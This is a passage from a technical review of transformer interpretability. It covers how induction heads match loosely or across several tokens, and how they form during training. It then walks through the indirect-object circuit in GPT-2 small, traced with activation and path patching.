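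To find out why, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, an approach that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had used to explain attention patterns. Suppose the residual stream is roughly the sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ at the current position, and of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ at an earlier one. Then, apart from scaling, the attention score is

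score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · uᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ vⱼᵀ

Each term shows how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position jointly raise the score. In literal induction, the largest term would pair "the current token is X" with "this token comes after X". Here the largest term paired an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head still attended to what came after a match, but it matched sounds instead of tokens.

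A similar calculation showed that the OV circuit worked as it does in literal copying, since the head attended to a line break and promoted a line break. Only the QK circuit's matching was loose. This is a clear case of an abstract behaviour that is close to ordinary induction, and it limits how much the random-token objection proves. The head does more in ordinary text than a repeated random sequence can show, but it still finds a match and copies what came next.

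The rhyme head also shows why a head can score differently on the two kinds of text. A repeated token rhymes with itself, so a head that matches on sound could do well on repeated random tokens. In verse, most of its matches would involve different tokens, and a score that counts only literal matches would miss them. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, first items of different lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes *concept* induction heads, which would also tend to score low because they attend to the ends of multi-token words instead of to the next token.

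In Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, perhaps because later heads have more abstract features to work with. But in the model that Olsson and colleagues studied, the translation head was in layer 7 and the literal copying head was in layer 21, so depth alone doesn't reliably predict what a head matches.

### Choosing among several matches

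Even with exact repetition, induction heads can differ in which earlier copy they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 1 attended mainly to the most recent earlier copy, head 6 preferred the first, and head 4 attended about equally to all of them. Head 7 was similar to head 4 but also attended to the tokens around the one it should copy.

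All of these heads could pass a test with two copies, where there is only one earlier copy to attend to. With more copies, a score that counts only attention to the most recent one would favour head 1 over head 6. Two studies could therefore rank the same heads differently because they calculate the score slightly differently.

Saanum and Schulz next scrambled the words in the third copy of the phrase, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each three times in mixed order. Because every version contained the same tokens, a head that matched single tokens would attend to all the versions. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the current version. Head 7 did not distinguish between versions during the first three phrases, but later attended mostly to the matching one.

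Saanum and Schulz suggest that the heads may be learning within the prompt, perhaps from their prediction errors. A simpler explanation for much of the result could be that the heads match more than one token at a time. Scrambling a phrase keeps its tokens but breaks up most of its adjacent pairs, so a head that matches two tokens in a row would not attend to the scrambled copy, even at the start. That would not obviously explain why head 7 took three phrases to separate the versions.

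There is good evidence that longer matches draw more attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, another open model, attended as it read 100 passages from four novels. A token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance. The ratio rose to 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones. One head went from 21 times the usual attention after one matching token to 176 times after two.

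Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw a related split among induction heads in GPT-2 Small, where some specialise in long matches and others work with short ones. They suggest this is one reason a model has several induction heads that otherwise seem redundant.

The standard test hides this difference because nearly all its matches are long. By the tenth token of the second copy, the last ten tokens all match the first copy. A head that responds only after three matching tokens will score almost as well as one that responds after a single match, since it misses only the first couple of positions. The two would behave very differently in ordinary text, where short matches are far more common.

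Ordinary text also offers clues that a random sequence lacks. Oskin selected 16 heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of the current token best predicted the model's next token, and compared them with a simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The rule and the heads picked the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads made a prediction, the heads were right and the rule was wrong. For example, the heads linked "to pay the" with "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene, and so predicted "coach".

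In about four-fifths of these cases, the occurrence the heads attended to shared no preceding token with the current text. The comparison partly explains this figure, because it includes only cases where the heads departed from a longest-match rule, and those tend to have short matches. The heads still seem to use the content of the scene when repetition alone would favor a different occurrence.

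Two-layer models are selective too. Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one such model. This is a network that breaks up a layer's output into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component was active when induction would predict "board" as the next token. In a million tokens of text, they found 68 places where the pattern fitted but the component was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and judged "board" to be the wrong prediction in each, often because repetition pointed more strongly to another token.

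### How much of ordinary attention is induction

Literal induction takes up very little of a model's attention in ordinary prose. Oskin set aside attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content. Sinks took up 60 percent of all attention, and Oskin categorized the rest by the position of the attended token. The token after the previous occurrence of the current one received 1.7 percent of this remaining attention, or about 0.7 percent of the total. A looser version of induction that matched the model's internal states instead of tokens accounted for another 1.7 percent of the remaining attention.

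These are averages over all heads, and some heads are much more specialised. The head that responded so strongly to two-token matches put about half of its non-sink attention on tokens that followed a match. A small share of attention can also have a large effect on predictions, but Oskin did not ablate any heads to measure that effect.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared the same heads on ordinary and repeated text. They measured how much each head in GPT-2 usually attends from one kind of token to another. They then used these averages and the tokens in a text to predict the head's output, and measured how far the actual output's direction differed from the prediction. A large difference means the head is responding to something specific in the context, such as token order.

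On ordinary web text, the induction heads were in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads by this measure. When Adler and colleagues showed the model each passage twice in a row, four known induction heads had the largest increases, between 0.48 and 0.64. On this scale, 0 means the same direction as predicted and 1 means a right angle to it. The induction heads rank low on ordinary text because it seldom contains the repetition they respond to.

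The result is evidence against induction being merely a fallback for these four heads. If the heads normally did elaborate, context-dependent work, their output in ordinary text should have been harder to predict. But the measure is an average over many positions, so it could hide rare elaborate behaviour. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the models in which Olsson and colleagues and Luger and colleagues found looser matching.

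### Heads with several functions

A head can also be polysemantic, meaning that it has unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues give a simple example from an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that this head helps calculate the width of the current line. It does this by attending from a line break to the previous one, with help from character-counting heads in the layer below.

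Across a broad sample of text, the head also connects the parts of split years and long words. The model's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". This resembles the behavior of a previous-token head, but this head does it only within particular kinds of split text.

Luger and colleagues tested whether these three behaviours are also distinct in the head's internal activity. They collected its queries, keys and outputs at places where it was strongly active, and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. They also covered most of the examples examined, so this head is unusually well understood.

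However, when Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had found no sign of this cut-off in ordinary text, and the attention patterns and feature pairs had both suggested that the head handles every year in that range.

A head can perform several functions more easily than a single MLP neuron can, because a head can write in many directions and use different ones for line widths, years and words. A neuron always writes in one direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish between its meanings.

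How common heads with several roles appear to be depends heavily on how researchers count. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten components most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads had several unrelated roles. Oskin also found that in Mistral-7B the median head put only 23 percent of its non-sink attention into its largest category. But when Oskin merged the narrow categories into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure specialists in nearby tokens. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mostly promotes the next item in a series, such as "third" after "second", but also completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens. Whether copying and counting are separate functions depends partly on how a function is defined.

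This evidence supports part of the objection to random-token tests, because it shows that a head's type, measured on one kind of text, can leave out most of what the head does. But the line-width head is not an induction head, and the GPT-2 results suggest that induction heads may be more specialized than most. We therefore can't infer from the line-width head how often heads with high induction scores have unrelated functions.

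### Labels that are too narrow

Some heads have one function, but researchers at first describe it too narrowly. Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 found a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. When Luger and colleagues looked at where this head was most active in ordinary text, none of the top examples were multiple-choice questions.

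In every case examined, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce content of that kind. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content was the correct answer. The head behaved similarly in a sentiment-classification prompt and in a dialogue between two speakers.

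These cases used different features, so the head could still have been doing several unrelated jobs. To check, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that were close to it afterward. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other settings. These features were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head's weights brought them together. The same check on the line-width head's handling of years found only features about years.

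Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague a description to test against every case. A vague description fits more examples than a precise one, so each match is weaker evidence.

The last example began with the opposite problem, a precise rule that fitted ordinary text poorly. A head in the middle layers attended between places, people and teams with no obvious pattern. Short test sentences suggested that it attended to the item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", it attended more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did.

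Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and described them all as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. They called this behaviour same-set suppression.

The head's weights produce this behavior by reversing the similarity between a country and its cities. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about zero. The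 head therefore gives the country's own cities low scores, and the foreign city gets more attention mainly because the others get less.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but the sentences were as artificial as a repeated random sequence. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text, the rule explained only part of what they saw. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and others connected places in the same region with no odd one out.

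One puzzling example did fit once they considered the information stored at a position as well as its token. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated word, "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a", which the later head's keys could read. The later head was comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia, though its attention pattern showed only a link between "Ivory" and "a".

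## When induction heads form: observing and altering training

Researchers who study only finished models can't tell when or why induction heads formed, so Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The models included small ones of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and larger ones of up to 13 billion parameters.

### An abrupt change early in training

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, and the token-loss difference jumped in the same period. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. It occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. The token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.) A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much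 probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The phase change also made a visible bump in the training loss curve. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but during the phase change the fall briefly sped up again. The loss averages over every kind of token, so a new skill such as arithmetic would hardly change it. The bump therefore suggests that the models improved on a large share of ordinary text.

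Most of the changes involved repeated tokens. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which had occurred before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This decline is better evidence for induction than the improvement, because many kinds of learning would help with "Dursleys" but few would make "Potter" harder to predict.

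One-layer models never formed induction heads. Their loss curves had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

In the other models, the token-loss difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models still predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues point out that the mechanisms behind the difference could vary even though its size is constant. Lowering the loss by another 0.4 is probably harder when it is already lower, so large models may use additional mechanisms by the end of training.

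### Other explanations for the timing

The shared timing is weaker evidence in the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each. One snapshot fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next, in most of these models, at about 4.3 billion. Two changes between those points would look simultaneous even if one came a billion tokens before the other. The small models don't have this problem, since the team saved 200 snapshots of each.

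Induction heads and better use of context could also have a common cause. Perhaps the model first learns at this point to pass information from one layer to the next. That would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms that need several heads in sequence to form, and the other mechanisms might account for much of the improvement.

The training schedule seems a less likely cause. In the small models, the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. That period overlaps with the phase change, but no other setting changed during it. The team also trained small models on books alone and saw the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on one particular sequence of examples.

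### Smeared keys

A stronger test is to make induction heads easier to form and see whether the token-loss difference rises sooner. Olsson and colleagues did this by mixing each key with the one before it, so that even a first-layer head can search for the preceding token. They call this modification smeared keys:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts α into a fraction between 0 and 1.

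Suppose a head learns a fraction of 0.3, and a full match between query and key scores 10. In the text X A B C A, the key at B is 30 percent B and 70 percent A. The query from the final A gives B a score of 7, each A a score of 3, and X and C a score of 0. After softmax, B gets 96 percent of the attention without help from an earlier layer.

With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is evidence against the common cause described above, because a model with one attention layer cannot learn to combine heads from different layers. But smeared keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token, whether or not it performs induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the token-loss difference, and that larger models may have other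 mechanisms.

### A formula for the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that when induction heads form depends on the training settings, even though the phase change came at a few billion tokens in models of such different sizes. They trained models of the GPT-2 design with 50 million to 350 million parameters and also used six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family with public training snapshots. For each model, they plotted the highest induction score of any head over time and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. They defined emergence as the first bend, where the score starts to climb.

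Two settings largely determined this point. The batch size, B, is the number of text sequences that the model processes before each weight update. The context length, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. Across 35 models, the number of tokens at emergence was approximately

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, B^0.63 is 5.74 and C^0.38 is 13.93, so N is about 46 million tokens. At 16,384 tokens per update, that is about 2,800 updates. When Aoyama and colleagues trained this configuration with three seeds, induction heads emerged after about 3,200 updates on average, or 53 million tokens.

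Doubling the batch size raises N, the number of tokens a model trains on before induction heads form, by 55 percent. Because each update covers twice as many tokens, the number of updates falls by 23 percent. Longer contexts also make induction heads form after more tokens but fewer updates.

Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads emerged. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, practically zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow emergence to shift by almost a factor of two in either direction across the range of sizes in the data. All the models above 350 million parameters also came from Pythia and shared one batch size and context length.

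The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986. Part of this agreement is automatic because both counts tend to grow with the number of tokens per update. In five harder tests, which predicted the number of updates for models not used to fit the formula, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance.

For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 820 million tokens, 18 times as many as for the batch size of 16, so there is no single window in which induction heads form. The formula may also explain why the models of Olsson and colleagues changed at similar times. They all used a context length of 8,192 and processed about a million tokens per update early in training. If model size matters little, models with the same settings should form induction heads at about the same point.

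Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, provide a check from outside the original data. They trained a 127-million-parameter model of the Llama design, with a different tokenizer and different web text, and it formed induction heads within the range that the formula suggests. The formula does much worse for the small models in which Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change:

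| Model design | Batch size | Context length | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two layers | 16 | 1,024 | 46 million tokens | 53 million |
| Llama, 12 layers | 8 | 2,048 | 39 million tokens | 21 to 42 million |
| Small models with the phase change | about 128 | 8,192 | 370 million tokens | 1 to 3 billion |

A context length of 8,192 is four times the longest in the fit. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads because a head has more tokens to search, and they saw hints of this at their own longest context lengths. The slow rise in the learning rate may also have slowed the small models.

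*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports later dates for two open models, with induction heads first detected at 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. OLMo 1B processed about as many tokens per update as Pythia, for which the formula gives less than a billion tokens. Xu waits until a head's attention passes a fixed threshold, while Aoyama and colleagues look for the start of the rise. Public snapshots from early training are also sparse. OLMoE's first one comes at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed long before. It is unclear whether the different measures and sparse snapshots explain the whole gap.

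### How much repetition a model needs

Context length also affects whether induction heads form. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, no head scored above chance with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95 percent of such contexts contain no repeated pair of tokens, so induction would almost never help.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, they fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected stretches of natural text with or without a repeated pair. Raising the share of stretches with a repeated pair made the induction score climb more steeply but did not clearly change when the climb began. When only 30 percent of the stretches contained a repeated pair, induction heads did not emerge.

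Aoyama and colleagues then split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran", three of the nine words are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "dog"), so frequency is one-third. Of those three, only the third "the" is followed by a word that followed it before, so reliability is also one-third.

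They generated artificial text that followed the word-pair statistics of web pages but had chosen levels of frequency and reliability, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed only when the combination was high enough. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

On this line, the predicted induction score of the best head is 0.5. If half of the tokens are repeats, about 20 percent of those repeats must have a familiar successor, and if only 1 percent are repeats, about 89 percent must. Reliability had more than twice as much effect as frequency. This makes sense because copying from an unreliable pattern produces wrong predictions.

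The boundary fits natural text badly. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, but models trained on this text with 64-token contexts still formed induction heads. One possible reason is that the artificial text applies the same rates everywhere, while real documents include tables, lists and names that repeat far more reliably than the average.

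Other properties of language also matter near the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages that differed in how common each word was, whether a word affected the next one, and whether words fell into categories with similar successors. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one language produced induction heads. Like natural languages, it had categories, a few very common words and many rare ones. In models trained on languages where a word had no effect on the next one, no head scored highly on prefix matching, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Other measures did show induction in some of these models, and Aoyama and colleagues could not explain the difference.

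### The examples that build induction heads

Averages like these cannot identify the documents that matter most. To find them, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example strengthened a particular head. Their estimate for an example z is

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

In this formula, −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the head's weights, and ∇f is the direction that most increases a measure of the head's induction behaviour. The matrix H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive result means training on z should strengthen the head.

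The highest-ranked examples were full of repeated structure. They included XML tags, LaTeX, code, database rows, and junk text that repeated the same few letters. The top 10 percent of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Since the formula only gives an estimate, Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. Removing the high-influence examples, which were at most 10 percent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating them made the heads form faster. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all versions, so the selected examples mainly changed how fast the heads formed.

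No small set of documents seems essential. Induction scores still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95 percent of the examples during this period. High-influence examples were also spread evenly through training, so a sudden supply of repetitive text did not cause the sudden rise in scores.

Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential examples for the 14-million-parameter model, then write programs to generate new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent in all four model sizes. For the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own most influential examples.

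In these experiments, the token-loss difference rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the two are linked, though they accept that hidden common causes are possible. Repetitive text could strengthen several mechanisms that use context at the same time. Ablation can target the induction heads more directly.

### How training finds two heads that need each other

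A standard induction head needs the output of a previous-token head, but a previous-token head doesn't help with induction until another head uses its output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how gradual training can still produce both in a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs.

Their task is a list of N items, each followed by its label. One of the items then appears again, and the model must give its label. All weights start at zero. If each item is a vector of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, but Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them along only 19 directions, however large D is. In experiments, three directions were enough to form an induction head:

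- α makes the first layer attend from each label to the item before it.
- β makes the second layer match the final item with the item recorded at each label.
- γ makes the output copy the label that the second layer retrieved.

Muşat and colleagues proved that γ grows first, then β, then α, so the previous-token step is learned last. At the start, both layers spread their attention evenly. The second layer therefore retrieves an average of the whole list, which includes a little of the correct label. Copying this average is slightly better than outputting nothing, so training increases γ.

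Uniform attention in the first layer also leaves a faint record of each item at its own label. For example, the third item is the fifth token. Its label, the sixth token, puts 1/6 of its attention on the item, while the next label, the eighth token, puts only 1/8 there. Earlier labels cannot attend to the item. The correct label therefore holds the strongest trace of the item, and β can grow by using that small advantage. Once γ and β are in place, sharper attention in the first layer improves the predictions immediately, and α grows fast. This plausibly explains both the long wait and the sudden change.

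The proof of the order assumes that training can change only these three directions, that the input vectors are all at right angles to each other, and that the answer is always in the last pair. Language models start from random weights and learn many other things at the same time, so they may not follow the same order.

In the theory, formation time also grows with the square of N, while Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. The difference between the tasks could explain this, because a longer list adds distractors but still provides only one prediction to learn from, while a longer stretch of ordinary text provides more predictions and more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for a conflict between their results and those from another artificial task.

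The pair of heads can form without natural language. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers on lists of random vectors. The last vector correlates with one earlier vector, and the model must output the vector that followed that earlier one, with some noise added. The lists have no common tokens or fixed pairs to memorise.

Gonon and colleagues found that previous-token and induction heads appeared together, just as the loss dropped, in GPT-2 and Llama designs with 2 to 32 layers. Some settings delayed or prevented this change, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head. The researchers then froze the attention layers of one trained model and fitted new input and output layers for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The model reached 90 percent accuracy with a third or less of the computation needed to train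 from scratch, so its heads were not specific to the random vectors. Several sequence models without attention did much worse on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

Gonon and colleagues also studied why attention becomes so selective. They fixed a perfect previous-token head in place and trained only the induction head's query-key matrix W. For each wrong position, they defined a margin:

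margin = (e_match − e_other)ᵀ W e_query

This margin is the score of the correct match minus the score of the wrong one. They proved that if training drives the loss to zero and meets certain technical conditions, W approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of W. W also keeps growing, so nearly all the attention ends up on the correct position. The theorem assumes that training succeeds rather than proving that it will. It also doesn't explain how the two heads form together, because the previous-token head is already in place.

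### Why so many models form induction heads

These findings make it less surprising that induction heads recur so widely. Induction improves predictions at many points in ordinary text, and two attention layers are enough to perform it. The theory suggests that even a partly formed circuit can improve predictions, so both heads need not form by chance.

Fittschen and colleagues measured how much the circuit helps early in training. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, then copied its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a new model whose other weights were random. After training on another 30 million words, the new model had 79 percent of the advantage it would have gained from copying all the trained layers. With six random heads in place of the circuit, the figure was 37 percent.

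The copied weights might have carried some knowledge of English, so the team also built an induction circuit by hand. A model that started with this circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for one that started with all the trained layers and 88.4 for one with random weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. This is strong evidence that the induction algorithm itself provided the advantage. Most of the advantage from the trained layers disappeared once the models that started with random weights formed their own induction heads.

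The architecture alone does not guarantee induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same architecture on an artificial language of matching brackets, and it formed none. Induction heads appeared only when the model was then trained on English, and no earlier than in a model that started from random weights. This suggests that induction heads are common partly because most language models learn from similar kinds of text.

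Induction heads also do not always keep that role throughout a single training run. In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in either group belonged to both. Some strong early induction heads had become attention sinks, and other heads had become induction heads late in training.

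## Tracing tasks through a model: where the named head types come from

The tests described so far start with a pattern, such as attention to the token after a match, and look for heads that show it. Many other head types come from circuit tracing, which starts with a task the model does well. Researchers find the heads the model relies on for that task, work out what each one contributes, and name each group of heads after its role.

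The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". They measured success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model on this task, presumably because "Mary" must also have a higher logit than every other token to count as correct.

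### Swapping activations between two prompts

Circuit tracing needs a second, corrupted prompt that removes the information the task depends on and changes little else. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so nothing singles out one name as the answer.

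In activation patching, researchers run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and record every head's output. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls, that head was carrying information needed for the task. The swap preserves information common to both prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next.

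The head might have affected the answer directly or by way of later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Rerun the original prompt with the chosen head's output from the corrupted run, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record how this changes the input to one target, such as the final logits or a later head's queries.
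3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the target's input, and measure the logit difference.

Suppose that ordinary patching of a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0, while patching only its path to the logits lowers it to 3.1. Most of the head's effect must then pass through later heads. (MLPs are free to change in step 2, so a "direct" path can still run through them.)

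The search works backward from the output. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. At each stage they examined where the new heads attended and what those heads wrote, and tested their interpretation with further experiments.

### The indirect-object circuit

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table follows them from input to output, with layers counted from 0:

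| Group | Heads | Layers | Attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" to first "John" | signals a repeated name and its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "and" to first "John" | records "John" at the next token |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" to "and" | signals a repeated name and its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" to second "John" | steers name-movers away from "John" |
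| Name-mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" to "Mary" | raises "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | 9 to 11 | varies | replaces missing name-movers |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" to the names | lowers the names it attends to |

The model first has to detect that "John" is repeated. Duplicate-token heads do this directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. Two of the three duplicate-token heads also attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences. The third doesn't, but it does attend to earlier copies of names in web text.

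The other route to the same information uses the induction algorithm, in which the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "and". In an ordinary repeated phrase they would then promote "and", which would be useless here. Instead, later heads use their output to detect that "John" is repeated and to locate its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode this. Two of the four induction heads passed both random-token tests for induction, while the other two had more diffuse attention. Wang and colleagues also looked for the pointer-arithmetic version of induction that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, but found no significant effect in this task.

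The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) carry the information to the end of the prompt. On average they put 51 percent of their attention on the second "John", and their output changes the name-movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this path, the name-movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The signal could identify the name to avoid or its position. To find out, the researchers patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts where one or both kinds of information were wrong. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

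logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. When both are correct, the formula predicts 3.30 and the measured value is 3.55. When the position is reversed but the name is correct, the formula predicts −1.32 and the measured value is −0.99, so the model is now more likely to predict "John". Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

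The name-movers put 59 percent of their attention on "Mary" and copy it to the output. They can copy other names too. When Wang and colleagues passed various names through these heads' OV circuits, the name was among the five tokens promoted most strongly more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The name-movers select "Mary" only because earlier heads direct their attention away from "John".

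Removing all three name-movers lowered the logit difference by just 5 percent, far less than their role suggested, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues identified the eight strongest of these backup name-movers. In the intact model, four already behaved much like name-movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The eight are grouped together because of how they respond when the name-movers are removed, so researchers could not identify this type from attention patterns alone.

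The two negative name-movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

### How much the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. This measure, called faithfulness, therefore can't show whether a circuit includes everything the model uses.

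A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, performance should drop equally in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst cases found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Heads outside the circuit must be able to compensate for much of the loss when certain heads inside it are removed. The study also left the MLPs intact when testing the circuit. Removing all of them after the first layer made the model prefer "John", so the 26 heads do not fully account for the computation.

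The 87 percent figure depends on how faithfulness is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit scored lower when outputs from individual corrupted prompts replaced the averages. The score also changed when the researchers removed connections between heads instead of whole heads, and it rose when they averaged over more corrupted prompts. Faithfulness scores for circuits in two models are comparable only if all of these choices are the same.

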